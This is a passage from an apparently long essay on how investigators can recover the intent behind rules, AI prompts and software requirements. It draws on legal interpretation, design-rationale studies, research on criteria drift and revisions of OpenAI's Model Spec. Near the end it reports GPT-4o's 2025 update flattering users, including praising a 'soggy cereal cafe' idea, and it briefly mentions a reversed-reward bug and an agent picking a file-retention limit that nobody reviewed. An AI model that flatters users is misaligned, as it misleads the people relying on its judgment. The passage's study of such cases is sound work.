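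Interpreters can also use other kinds of argument alongside purpose. *Argumentation and explanation in the law* lists several that the legal theorists Neil MacCormick and Robert Summers identified, including arguments from ordinary meaning and from coherence with the rest of a statute. If the assistant's instructions also required it to ask before doing anything it couldn't undo, coherence would count against deleting the drafts, whatever the purpose of the sentence about tidiness. Coherence wouldn't settle the case of the photographs, because the assistant could easily move them back.

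### Laws that stop short of their purposes

An interpreter who has found the right purpose can still give it too much weight. *Rodriguez v. United States* (1987) concerned a law that required at least two extra years in prison for people who committed a felony while on bail. A trial judge had suspended the extra sentence under a general power that judges already had. The appeals court ruled that the judge couldn't do this, partly because suspended sentences would weaken the law's deterrent effect. The Supreme Court reversed, observing that "no legislation pursues its purposes at all costs" and that deciding how much to sacrifice for an aim is the essence of a legislature's choice.

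Designers' rules can also be compromises. Suppose the company's product team wanted the assistant to organize everything on the computer, its security team wanted it to touch as little as possible, and they agreed to let it tidy the downloads folder. An investigator who knew only that the rule was meant to help people find things might conclude that it should also cover the documents folder, which would undo the agreement even though it served the rule's purpose.

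Posner had anticipated this objection. He thought Hart and Sacks paid too little attention to the deals behind legislation, and he told judges to follow the terms of a compromise wherever they could identify them. The third question in *Heydon's Case* also allows for compromise, because it covers the remedy Parliament chose as well as the problem it faced. In *Rodriguez*, the Supreme Court objected to assuming "simplistically" that whatever furthers a law's main aim must be the law, but a careful purposivist needn't assume this.

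These replies work when the compromise has left some trace, such as the words "downloads folder". They are less convincing when the only sign of it is an omission, since an author who forgot about the documents folder and one who agreed to leave it out would both have left it unmentioned. Textualists tend to treat such a gap as deliberate, and purposivists as an oversight. Small teams working quickly probably leave more gaps by oversight than legislatures do, but that is a guess about teams in general and weak evidence about a particular rule.

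### Do readers agree about letter and purpose?

If purpose were easy to infer, people reading the same rule separately should mostly reach the same result. Psychologists and legal scholars have tested how people apply rules by writing cases in which a rule's wording conflicts with its purpose. For example, a household might ban shoes indoors to keep the floor clean. A guest in brand-new shoes would break the rule without dirtying the floor, but the rule's wording would allow muddy socks.

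In *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020) found that people relied more on a rule's text than on its purpose when judging whether somebody had broken it. Moral purposes affected their answers when conditions favored spontaneous judgment, while analytic conditions made them keep closer to the text. The researchers suggest that the dispute between textualists and purposivists partly reflects two styles of reasoning that vary within the same person as well as between people. An investigator who asks reviewers to think hard about what a prompt meant may therefore get more literal answers, which aren't necessarily closer to what its author intended.

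*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger survey experiment at 15 field sites in different cultures. People again widely relied on the letter of a rule over its spirit, but how strongly they did so varied markedly between sites, because people's moral opinion of an act affected their judgments more in some cultures than in others. Legal experts were more inclined than laypeople to disregard their moral opinions altogether. A reader who departs from the text may therefore be following her own moral views rather than a purpose she found in the rule.

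The project, which had 5,794 participants, also tested why people favor the text. Hannikainen and colleagues paired participants who couldn't communicate and rewarded them for giving the same answer, which made them keep more closely to the literal meaning. The researchers think literal meaning is a focal point, an answer that people can expect others to choose too. Coordination is a good reason for a community to follow the letter of its laws, but it also makes agreement between reviewers harder to interpret. Reviewers who know their answers will be compared may agree on the literal reading because it is the easiest to coordinate on, even if each suspects that the author meant something else.

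### Fifty-two versions of a speed limit

Participants in those experiments only judged whether somebody had broken a rule. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues had 52 programmers turn a rule into software, which is closer to what AI designers do. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy. They received speed data from the onboard computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius and a dataset of speed limits, and had two weeks to write a program that would find violations and issue mock tickets.

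One group had to implement the letter of the law and another its intent. A third received a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and an attorney had checked, along with a spoken briefing on it.

The students worked separately. *Strict-ish liability*, on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, reports that for the same hour-long drive, their programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Programs by students told to follow the letter of the law were especially likely to issue far more tickets than a police officer would. The written specification reduced the differences but did not eliminate them.

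Part of this spread comes from the instructions, so it overstates how much people would disagree if they all tried to follow the law's intent. But the students also had to settle questions that the speed limit left open. A sensor takes readings continuously, so they had to decide whether a driver who speeds for a minute has committed one offense or dozens. Hills also pushed the car over the limit even when the driver had set the cruise control exactly at the limit. The legislators who wrote speeding laws had roadside police officers in mind, so they had little reason to consider either problem.

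Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) adds that when the researchers asked the students whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one said no. The one who said yes wanted a secret exemption for herself. Many had apparently written rules whose results they didn't like, and could see this as soon as someone asked.

Other attempts to turn laws into code have had similar trouble. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026), a study of ambiguity in Italy's electoral law, attributes divergent outcomes to each implementer having to interpret the text independently. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2024) had people with legal training encode parts of Australia's Copyright Act. Manual and automatic checks made the participants' versions significantly more similar, but participants still had difficulty interpreting the law. The checks mainly tested whether the code followed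 the programming language's conventions, so some of the added similarity may not reflect agreement about the law's meaning.

People can also agree on the wrong answer. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, gave 15 teams an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code to turn into a tool that would advise ordinary users. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. Most of the tools gave incorrect advice and made the law look stricter than it is, even when the team included a law student. The participants didn't recognize the errors. An investigator who compared these tools might have mistaken their shared strictness for Congress's intent.

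These experiments suggest that telling readers to follow a rule's intent leaves them a great deal to decide. None of them measured how well readers recover an author's intention. Most had no real author to ask, and nobody compared the speeding programs with the legislators' views.

### Where the interpreter has to choose

Purpose can still rule out some of the students' programs. Legislators limit speed largely for safety, and how often a sensor takes a reading has nothing to do with how dangerous a drive is. A program that issues a ticket for every reading over the limit therefore can't be what the legislators wanted, even though none of them had thought about sensors.

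The same purpose, safety, doesn't determine how much speeding to tolerate. Police officers usually ignore the first five or ten miles per hour over the limit, and a programmer following the intent of the law might copy them. But that is a custom among those who enforce the law. The law's authors may never have approved of it, may have accepted it, or may have set the limit low because they expected it. A programmer can't infer from safety alone whether to allow five or ten, or whether to count a long stretch of speeding as one offense or three.

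Posner advised that a judge who can't work out what the legislators would have wanted should choose the reading that gives the most reasonable result, while remembering that the legislators might not have found it reasonable. This is sensible advice for someone who has to decide a case, but a judge who follows it is no longer working out what the legislators meant. The colleague who has to say whether the assistant may rename files is in the same position. She can pick a good rule and add it to the instructions under her own name, but she has no grounds for attributing it to the employee who left.

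## How much of the reasoning behind software requirements survives?

The colleague used that month's surviving support tickets to work out why somebody had written "Keep the user's files tidy." Software engineers are often in her position when they change systems that other people designed. Researchers have studied how often engineers can still find the reasons for the original design choices.

A requirement states something a system must do or a property it must have, such as "The assistant must not leave temporary files on the desktop." It usually begins with a stakeholder, meaning anyone with an interest in the system, such as a user with a complaint. An analyst talks to the stakeholders and writes a requirements document, designers decide how the system will meet each requirement, and programmers write the code. The reasons for a requirement can be lost at any of these steps. The document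 may include the rule about temporary files but leave out the complaints that led to it, and the code may contain only an instruction to save files in a certain folder. A programmer who reads that instruction two years later can't tell from it that anyone had complained.

### Tracing a requirement to its source

Requirements traceability is the ability to follow a requirement through its life in both directions. Links forward to the code let a team check whether it has built everything in the requirements document, while links back to the people and discussions that produced the document help it find out what somebody meant. Gotel and Finkelstein (1994), in *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem*, found that the available tools mainly supplied forward links, but most of the problems practitioners blamed on poor traceability came from missing backward links.

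Their research took a year and involved more than 100 practitioners. Thirty-seven of them joined focus groups at five sites of one British company. The researchers also sent out 80 short questionnaires and 39 longer ones, with response rates of 69 and 85 percent respectively.

When practitioners couldn't find a written reason, they looked for someone who knew it. They agreed that the most useful facts about a requirement's history were who had first asked for it and who had worked on it. But the problem they mentioned most often was being unable to find or reach those people. Sometimes company politics prevented it, and sometimes nobody had kept track of who was involved. Projects split among several teams had the most trouble. Gotel and Finkelstein give no percentages for these answers, so their study is better evidence of what information goes missing than of how often it does.

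Gotel and Finkelstein didn't expect documents to replace conversation. A written record can't anticipate every later question, so people also have to supply information when somebody needs it. Gotel and Finkelstein noted that people do this with hindsight, which is a serious weakness when the goal is to recover original intent. An interviewer can make it worse by suggesting false reasons. But Gotel and Finkelstein also thought people would find it increasingly hard to reproduce the details without notes from the time, so even an incomplete record can improve a later interview.

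### What architects write down

Software architects make the large decisions about how a system fits together. *A Survey of Architecture Design Rationale* (Tang, Ali Babar and colleagues, 2008) asked them about design rationale, the reasons for a design choice, including the options rejected. The researchers sent 547 invitations, some forwarded by others, mainly in the Asia-Pacific region, and analyzed 81 responses from people with an average of 17 years in the industry. Respondents rated how often they used and documented nine kinds of reason, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). The table gives the share who answered 4 or 5 for six of them.

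| Kind of reason | Often use it | Often document it |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints on the design | 88% | 83% |
| Assumptions | 64% | 79% |
| Benefits | 85% | 69% |
| Tradeoffs between alternatives | 64% | 49% |
| Certainty that the design would work | 85% | 47% |
| Weaknesses | 56% | 36% |

Architects often write down their assumptions, which would help an investigator learn what they expected. They record their doubts much less often, and an investigator would need those to learn whether the architects had foreseen a loophole. Only 43 percent regularly documented the options they had discarded.

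When asked why they didn't document their reasons, 60 percent of respondents cited a lack of time or money and 42 percent a lack of standards. Only 10 percent said it wasn't useful. The survey may overstate how often people record their reasons, because those who answer questions about design rationale probably care about it more than most. Also, nobody checked the respondents' documents, and 63 percent said they documented their reasons completely, which is hard to reconcile with the table.

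Of the 66 architects who answered the survey's question about forgetting, 41 percent said they often forgot the reasons for their own decisions, and only two said they never did. Forgetting may be more common than they reported, because an architect who has unknowingly replaced a forgotten reason with a plausible one will believe she remembers the original.

Lost reasoning causes problems for programmers who have to change somebody else's code. For *Software Development at Microsoft Observed* (2005), Venolia, DeLine and LaToza asked Microsoft developers which problems on a list they had. The most common was understanding the rationale behind a piece of code, which 66 percent agreed was a problem for them. *Maintaining mental models* (2006), by the same three researchers, describes developers exploring code and interrupting teammates to recover such knowledge, then keeping it only in their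 own memories, so the next person who needs it has to start again.

For *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams* (2007), Ko, DeLine and Venolia watched 17 developers at a large software company in 90-minute sessions. The questions the developers most often had to put off included why somebody had written code in a particular way. Often the only person who knew the answer to a question wasn't available.

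### Two ways to record an argument

Researchers have devised structured methods for recording reasons before people forget them. In an issue-based information system, or IBIS, which Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed in 1970, people record an issue, the positions that would resolve it, and the arguments for and against each position. The team behind the file assistant might have written this:

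- **Issue:** Where should the assistant keep its temporary files?
- **Position:** On the desktop. *For:* users can see what it is doing. *Against:* users can't find their own documents.
- **Position:** In a separate folder. *For:* the desktop stays clear. *Against:* users may not know that the folder exists.

The other method, called questions, options and criteria, or QOC, judges every option against the same criteria. Allan MacLean and colleagues at a Xerox laboratory in England developed it in the late 1980s. For the question of where to keep temporary files, it might give this:

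| Option | Can users find their own documents? | Can users see the assistant's work? |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop | Often not | Yes |
| Separate folder | Yes | Only if they know where to look |

If the team chose the separate folder, the table shows that they cared more about people finding their documents than seeing the assistant's work. Either record would also show that the team was discussing the assistant's own files, not the user's thesis drafts.

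The IBIS record is usually better evidence of what people were thinking than the QOC table, because a team can write it during the discussion and include arguments that turned out to be bad. Designers construct the QOC table to explain the design, and MacLean and his colleagues didn't intend it as a transcript, so it can contain criteria that nobody thought of until after the decision.

Few teams keep up either kind of record. Tang and colleagues report that their architects used word processors, spreadsheets and general design software rather than tools such as gIBIS, a program for recording IBIS discussions. Gotel and Finkelstein's findings help explain why. Recording reasons takes work that often benefits somebody else, so managers treat it as optional. Even a diligent team can't predict what later readers will want to know, so its records can leave their questions unanswered.

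### Documents that fake a rational process

A complete set of documents can still give a false picture of how a team reached its decisions. In *A Rational Design Process*, Parnas and Clements (1986) advised designers to create such a picture deliberately. They argued that nobody derives software step by step from its requirements. Customers don't know exactly what they want, designers discover important facts while building, and some projects begin because somebody wants to try out a favorite idea. But later readers want to understand the program, and the story of its discovery would only distract them. Parnas and Clements therefore recommended writing the documents that an ideal process would have produced, just as mathematicians publish a polished proof instead of their first one.

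Parnas and Clements say that a team that changes its design should rewrite the affected documents "to look as if the change had been the original design". This helps a programmer who needs to know how the system works now, but it could badly mislead someone trying to recover the original intent. If the company responds to the lost thesis drafts by adding a requirement that the assistant never delete a user's files, and then updates its documents this way, anyone who reads only the current version will conclude that the team had meant this all along. Parnas and Clements knew that polishing has this effect, and remarked that textbook examples of program design show what the author "wishes he had done, not what actually did happen".

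Documents written by their method still have some value as evidence, because the method also required designers to record every alternative they considered and rejected, with the reasons. If the team had considered letting the assistant delete old drafts and decided against it, that entry would be much more informative than the polished requirement. Version control software, which keeps dated copies of earlier drafts, can also show when a requirement first appeared, so an investigator should ask for the document's history as well as its latest version.

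### Reading goals back out of code

If no documents survive, an investigator can try to work backward from the code. In 2005 Yijun Yu and colleagues published a method for recovering stakeholders' goals from old software and demonstrated it on two email programs. They used the programmers' comments to divide the code into meaningful pieces, worked out how the pieces fitted together, and turned the result into a tree of goals and subgoals. Such a tree can show that one part of a program exists to help another part send a message, but not which alternatives the programmers rejected. Its quality also depends partly on how well they wrote their comments.

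A reader also can't tell from code alone whether a behavior was a goal or a mistake. Someone who inferred the researchers' goals from the OpenAI code with the reversed reward sign would conclude that they wanted sexually explicit text.

*Lore* (2026), a proposal for storing reasons alongside code, identifies tests and commit history as evidence of what programmers intended. Tests show what should be true of a program. The commit history, which contains the notes programmers attach to the changes they save, should show why they made each change. A test is better evidence of intent than the code it checks, because somebody had to state the desired result separately. But commit messages are often uninformative, and *Lore* gives the example "refactor: clean up utils".

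### Prompts without reasons

Developers explain changes to prompts no better. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,262 prompt changes in 243 public software projects that use language models. Of 931 commit messages, only 204 (21.9 percent) mentioned the prompt change. Of those, 142 were as vague as "Update prompts" or "Tweak prompts". The other 62, less than 7 percent of the total, were specific, but only some gave a reason. One was "Add explanation of when to use SUM vs. COUNT", from which a reader can only guess that the model had been confusing the two.

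These figures may overstate the loss. The researchers used a language model to find the relevant messages, and it may have missed some. About 60 percent of the commits that changed prompts added features, so a message could have explained the feature without mentioning the prompt. Developers may also have discussed their reasons elsewhere. But tests rarely made up for the missing explanations. The researchers tried to compare old and new prompts in 101 projects and managed it in only seven, because the others lacked suitable tests or example inputs.

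Missing reasons matter most when instructions conflict. Tafreshipour and colleagues confirmed 15 changes that had made a prompt inconsistent. One prompt asked for chapters of "a meaningful length and not short", and later said "Keep it short!" The commit history can show which instruction came second, but without a recorded reason, nobody can tell whether the author had changed her mind or forgotten the first instruction.

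Developers also omit requirements from their prompts. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) compiled 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products). They wrote prompts that each stated 10 of the 20 requirements for a task, then checked whether models met the other 10. In 41.1 percent of cases, a model met an unstated requirement more than 98 percent of the time. The figure was 70.7 percent for requirements about format and 22.9 percent for requirements that apply in particular circumstances.

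This makes an omission hard to interpret. If the prompt for a travel assistant doesn't mention the weather, its developer may not have cared about weather warnings or may never have thought of them. She may also have seen the model already giving warnings and decided she didn't need to ask. That can be sensible, because long lists of instructions make models less reliable. When prompts stated 19 requirements, GPT-4o met them 85 percent of the time on average, while models given a single requirement met it 98.7 percent of the time.

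The behavior can then change even though the prompt doesn't. Across model updates, large drops in performance were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48 percent less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. A developer who says she always wanted skimmable text may be right, but she can't confirm it from the prompt or the old outputs, because the model wrote that way without being asked. She could confirm it with a test for skimmable text saved before the update.

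Yang and colleagues compiled their requirements with the help of a language model and kept those that at least one of three human judges considered important. Their experiment therefore measures how well models fill gaps but doesn't show how often real developers leave out something they want.

### When an AI writes the code

In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that 75 percent of the company's new code was generated by AI and approved by engineers, up from 50 percent the previous fall. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), which cites these figures, observes that reviewers could once ask the author of a change about it. Once an AI agent's session ends, there is no author to ask. The developer who gave the agent its task may still be there, but she may know only what she asked for, not why the code does it that way.

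The software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey uses the term "intent debt" for the absence of explicit goals, constraints and reasons. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), she warns that developers may accept AI-written code without understanding it as well as if they had written it themselves. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a study of practitioners' accounts, adds that a team may not notice such gaps in understanding until it has to change the system or deal with an incident. By then, hindsight can affect the team's explanations.

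AI has improved the evidence in one respect, because programmers now type instructions to an agent, whereas they used to explain many decisions in hallway conversations that left no record. According to *Tracybot* (2026), which presents a tool for linking AI-written code to the prompts behind it, a developer's conversations with the agent contain what she decided, why, and what she ruled out. But they stay in her private history, where teammates can't see them and she can easily lose them. A surviving log would be much better evidence than her memory.

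Some teams also save the plans that agents work from. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools in Open-Source Software* (2026) examined 85 such files and found that developers had revised only seven after first saving them. An unrevised plan may be out of date, but it is useful for recovering original intent because nobody has rewritten it to match a later design. However, 27 of the files came from commits that credited an AI as a co-author. If an agent wrote the plan and a developer approved it after a quick look, the plan may contain reasons the developer never had.

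Sometimes there may be no human reason to recover. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites Konrad and colleagues' argument that agents now make architectural decisions that nobody reviews. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) points out that few studies have examined how often developers fail to understand the code they approve. Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a recycle bin to the file assistant, and a year later somebody asks her why it keeps deleted files for only 30 days. She might give a sensible answer about disk space and believe it, much as people in the choice blindness experiments explained choices they hadn't made. The agent's log could show that she never mentioned a time limit and that the agent picked 30 days itself.

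## How can a recovered intention be told from a changed mind?

After a user complains, the developer whose file assistant keeps deleted files for only 30 days might say it should have been 90. She may have wanted 90 days from the start and failed to check what the agent had written, or she may have had no number in mind until a user came looking for a file on day 40. The correction is the same whether she is recovering her original intention or has changed her mind, so the team has little reason to work out which is true. She may not know herself, since people who change their minds often remember having held the new opinion all along.

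### Why requirements change

Software engineers expect customers to change their requests during a project. A 1988 paper by Barry Boehm and Philip Papaccio is the usual source for the estimate that requirements change by about 25 percent over a typical project. In 2000 Boehm described users who answer questions about their requirements with "I'll know it when I see it" (IKIWISI). If such users approve a requirements document before they have anything to look at, the document is partly a guess about what they will like.

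A requirement can change without anybody changing their mind. *Impact of requirements volatility on software architecture* (2019) lists seven causes of changing requirements, including ambiguous requirements, distorted information and poor communication. If a team corrects a requirement for one of these three reasons, the customer may have wanted the same thing throughout, and only the document was wrong. Two other causes, new user needs and a changed business environment, do alter what people want. Staff turnover is harder to classify. If a new manager wants something her predecessor didn't, the team's position has changed, although neither manager has changed their mind.

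Vague records make these causes hard to tell apart. *Requirements Volatility in Software Architecture Design* (2026) describes a company where some entries on the list of planned work had only a name, and nobody knew why they were there. Most entries did include the customer's conditions for accepting the work, but often as a couple of abstract lines. If the customer later asks for something different, an entry this vague may fit both requests.

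The timing of change requests can help. If many arrive just after users first try a working version, the users are probably reacting to what they saw. But no single pattern is normal. According to *Impact of Software Requirement Volatility Pattern on Project Dynamics* (2011), change requests rose exponentially in a NASA case study, while other researchers have described an exponential decline.

### Criteria drift

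Boehm's problem is worse for people who judge AI outputs, because they often have to state their standards before they know what the system will produce. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named the resulting change in standards "criteria drift". They watched nine industry practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that drafts automatic checks for a language model's outputs and picks those that best match the user's grades. They supplied a task in which a model had to list up to three well-known people or things mentioned in each of 100 tweets, without listing hashtags.

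The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading. Some went back and changed earlier grades. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one of them said. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria.

Two participants, for example, had a criterion that the listed names should be proper nouns. At first they marked an output as bad if even one name wasn't. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most names be proper nouns. If either of them later said "I only ever meant most of them", the early grades would show otherwise. Past approvals and rejections are useful evidence because they show how somebody applied a standard before she had a reason to revise it.

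The rule about hashtags is less clear. For a tweet containing "#Nike", one participant didn't want Nike listed at all, while another wanted it listed without the symbol. Shankar and colleagues suggest that such disagreements can come from tacit criteria, which people hold but haven't put into words. They also say the first participant's case can count as criteria drift, because the participant could refine the criterion only after grading several outputs. The standard was part of that participant's original intent only if the participant already held it, tacitly, before grading. The participant sounded unsure about hashtags while grading, which suggests there was no settled view to express, but people can also sound unsure when they are struggling to explain a view they do hold.

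Grades can also stay the same after a person's mind has changed. One participant twice gave a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades, without believing the output was bad.

The reverse happens too. In *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025) studied 15 practitioners who refined criteria for an AI evaluator over 131 evaluations. The practitioners made their criteria more specific or more general, but they also changed their own judgments of the outputs. After such a process, a rule and the grades may agree perfectly because the designer has adjusted each to fit the other. A team that saves only the final versions of both will have no record of what the designer originally thought.

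Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled their participants' criteria, because the criteria depended on the outputs. They compare this to how courts keep refining their standards as new cases come in.

### Learning from outputs or fitting them

Seeing an output can remind someone of a standard she already had, teach her something new about what she needs, or just get her used to what the system does. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) studied how much seeing outputs shapes people's criteria. Five dietitians, five math teachers and ten people who had used such services wrote criteria after reading only a prompt, then revised or added to them after reading three outputs. Five language models did the same.

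Many of the additions corrected mistakes. When one output recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling for weight loss, a dietitian added a criterion forbidding both. She presumably disapproved of these diets before the study, and the output only gave her a reason to say so. So a criterion that someone writes after seeing the behavior can still express what she thought before.

Other additions reflected features of the outputs. The dietitians and math teachers wrote no criteria about visual formatting before seeing any outputs. After reading outputs with headings and bulleted lists, the dietitians wrote an average of 1.4 such criteria and the math teachers wrote 1.8. The language models also tended to base their new criteria on features of the outputs, and the criteria of all the groups became more alike.

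Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is criteria drift or overfitting, which in machine learning means matching a few examples so closely that the result works badly on others. They think people may have updated their beliefs in response to the same evidence, which would also explain the convergence. Their experiment can't settle the question because everyone read the outputs before the second stage, so nobody knows how many criteria the participants would have added after only rereading the prompt.

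A team could test this by showing outputs from a different model to the designer. If she now wants bulleted lists because she has learned that patients find them easier to follow, she should still want them when that model writes in paragraphs. If she drops the requirement, she was probably just describing the outputs in front of her.

### One idea rated twice

To measure a change in standards, researchers need people to judge the same thing twice. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in their own fields, in two rounds a median of 23 days apart. In each round they rated six AI-generated ideas and a control, an idea from a recent paper by other people. The control was the same both times, but participants didn't know they would see it again. They scored each idea's overall quality from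 0 to 10 and rated it on eight narrower qualities, such as originality and clarity.

Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues adjusted an AI evaluator to match the first ratings. They then used it to choose six ideas for each participant from the same pool of 100 as the first six. The second-round ideas scored 0.29 points higher on average, so the adjustment seemed to have worked.

But the control had gone up by 0.44 points, although nobody had changed its wording. The researchers subtracted each person's change on the control from that person's change on the AI ideas, which turned the average gain of 0.29 into a loss of 0.16. About half of the AI ideas had appeared in both rounds, so the researchers repeated the calculation with only the ideas that had appeared in a single round. This reduced a gain of 0.57 to 0.12, which was not statistically significant.

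The study is weaker evidence of a general drift than its title suggests. The rise in the control's score wasn't statistically significant either, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01. A separate group of 24 people rated the same seven ideas in both rounds, and their scores rose by only 0.13, which could easily be chance. Adjusting the evaluator may still have produced a modest gain, since the interval for the corrected result runs from −0.77 to 0.45.

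Zhang and colleagues have better evidence that individuals are inconsistent. The reliability of the control's two scores was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everybody gave it the same score both times. They calculate that one person's score has to move by about 4.4 points before we can be confident that the change is more than noise. So a designer who gives an output a 7 in March and a 4 in April may not have changed her standards.

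The participants' priorities seemed steadier than their scores. The researchers found no significant change in how much originality, clarity and the other qualities counted toward the overall score. If designers are similar, they may be better at saying which qualities they cared about than how good an output had to be. But three weeks is a short time, and none of these scientists had just seen their own system fail.

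### Correcting for a change in standards

Designers can use the same approach. An anchor case is an unchanged example that someone judges both before and after, and it shows how far her standards have moved:

shift = anchor's later rating − anchor's earlier rating

rating on the old standard = new output's rating − shift

Suppose a designer rated an example of the file assistant's work 7 out of 10 before the thesis drafts disappeared, and rates the same example 5 now. Her standards have tightened by two points, so a new output she rates 5 corresponds to a 7 on her old standard. If the team used to accept anything rated 6 or higher, she would once have accepted this output, and the claim "we never meant to allow that" is probably false.

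With only one anchor, a shift of two points is well within the noise that Zhang and colleagues found. Several anchors would help because random errors partly cancel. If her ratings were as noisy as those of the Duke researchers and the errors were independent, the smallest average shift she could detect with *n* anchors would be 4.4 / √*n*, so she would need five anchors to detect a shift of two points. The new output's rating is noisy too, so the converted score would still be rough.

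More anchors won't help if her standards have changed by different amounts for different cases. After the thesis drafts were lost, she might have become much stricter about deleting files but no stricter about sorting them.

| Anchor case | Rating before | Rating now | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts downloads into folders | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Renames files with unclear names | 7 | 5 | −2 |
| Deletes duplicate photographs | 8 | 3 | −5 |

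Now the assistant moves some old drafts into an archive folder, and she rates this a 5. On her old standard it would be a 5, a 7 or a 10, depending on which anchor she uses. Averaging the three gives about 7.3, but that number is meaningless unless archiving resembles all three anchors equally. She has to decide which anchor archiving most resembles, and if she can't, she can't use the method to recover what she used to think.

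The Duke study offers only limited reassurance about this. Zhang and colleagues found no sign that highly rated controls drifted differently from poorly rated ones. But each participant had a single control, so their main study can't show whether one person's standards moved by the same amount for different ideas. In Shankar and colleagues' study, standards plainly moved unevenly. A list of only proper nouns would have passed both before and after the two participants relaxed their rule, so as an anchor it would have shown no shift, even though their standard for mixed lists had changed.

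Anchors also mislead when people recognize them. A designer who remembers giving an example 7 may give it 7 again to be consistent, as one of Shankar and colleagues' participants did with other grades. Mixing the anchors, unlabeled, with new outputs is safer. The earlier rating must come from a record made before the failure, because hindsight could distort a remembered rating.

### A change announced in public

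Sometimes designers say openly that they have changed what they want. OpenAI published a revised Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company revised it because models now take more consequential actions, and so need to understand people's intentions and values in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company reorganized the document around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also added guidance on using context and retired most of its detailed style rules.

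OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) argues that published rules "constrain change by requiring any change to be explicit". Anyone who wants to know what the company asked for in September 2026 can read the text in force then, without relying on what its employees remember.

A change in the text doesn't always mean a change of mind. The March article mentions a rule that advised earlier models to show their work before answering problems that require calculation. According to OpenAI, newer models learn to do this anyway. If OpenAI deletes such a rule because models no longer need it, the company may still want them to show their work.

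A company's description of a change can also be incomplete. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Mowshowitz compares the old and new texts and finds them similar in philosophy and in practice. But he objects that guidance to "love humanity" and "be curious", which used to have its own sections, was cut back under the label of style. He thinks loving humanity is not a matter of style. A reader who relied on the announcement might not realize that this guidance had changed.

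The revision also moved the principle on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority, which users can't override, to one they explicitly can. Mowshowitz reports an AI model's assessment that this makes no practical difference. But it could formally matter to someone judging an incident from September in which a user had told the model not to worry about side effects. The user could waive the principle under the new text but not under the old one, so an investigator has to apply the version in force at the time.

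OpenAI's own measurements have this problem. It published a chart showing that successive models followed the Model Spec better, but acknowledged that testing older models against newer policies had a small effect on the trend. Those models lose marks for breaking rules that didn't exist when OpenAI trained them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck, so more changes seem likely.

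### When the old intention still matters

Even if the designers' judgment has improved, knowing what they used to think helps decide who was responsible. Imagine that the designer in the anchor example had approved the deletion of duplicate photographs, and that an engineer relied on her rating of 8 when he built the feature. If she now says that the assistant was never meant to delete anything, the engineer will seem to have misread her instructions, when in fact he followed them and she later changed her mind. Users who relied on what the company used to say have a similar interest in the truth.

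Knowing the old intention also helps a team find out what went wrong. If the assistant did what the designer wanted at the time, the fault was in her judgment, and clearer wording or better training wouldn't have prevented it. If it did something she already opposed, then the wording or the training failed, and the same weakness may affect other rules. A team that mistakes a changed mind for a recovered intention will look for a technical fault that doesn't exist.

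The difference between a recovered intention and a changed mind matters much less when the team is deciding what to build next. A court may have to apply an old law until the legislature changes it, but designers can usually rewrite their own specification. If the developer now has good reason to keep deleted files for 90 days, it doesn't matter that she was once happy with 30.

Newer judgment isn't always better, though. The two participants who relaxed their rule about proper nouns did so after seeing outputs that broke it. They may have realized the rule was too strict, or they may have got used to a model that couldn't follow it. A designer who has just dealt with a lost thesis could make the opposite mistake and forbid deletions that most users want.

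It therefore helps to ask her what she knows now that she didn't know when she wrote the rule. The developer can answer that at least one user looked for a deleted file after 40 days. That is a reason to keep files longer, and she can check how many other users do the same. If she can't name anything she has learned, the team should compare her new standard with the old one on some fresh cases before adopting it.

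## What did developers say when their own systems surprised them?

Companies sometimes have to explain a system's surprising behavior in public, and four such cases are documented well enough to compare. In each case, it helps to separate what the designers wrote beforehand from what they said afterwards, and the parts of their account that outsiders can check from the parts that depend on hindsight.

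### A chatbot that flattered its users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained that it praised almost anything. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. The model replied that it had potential. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the release.

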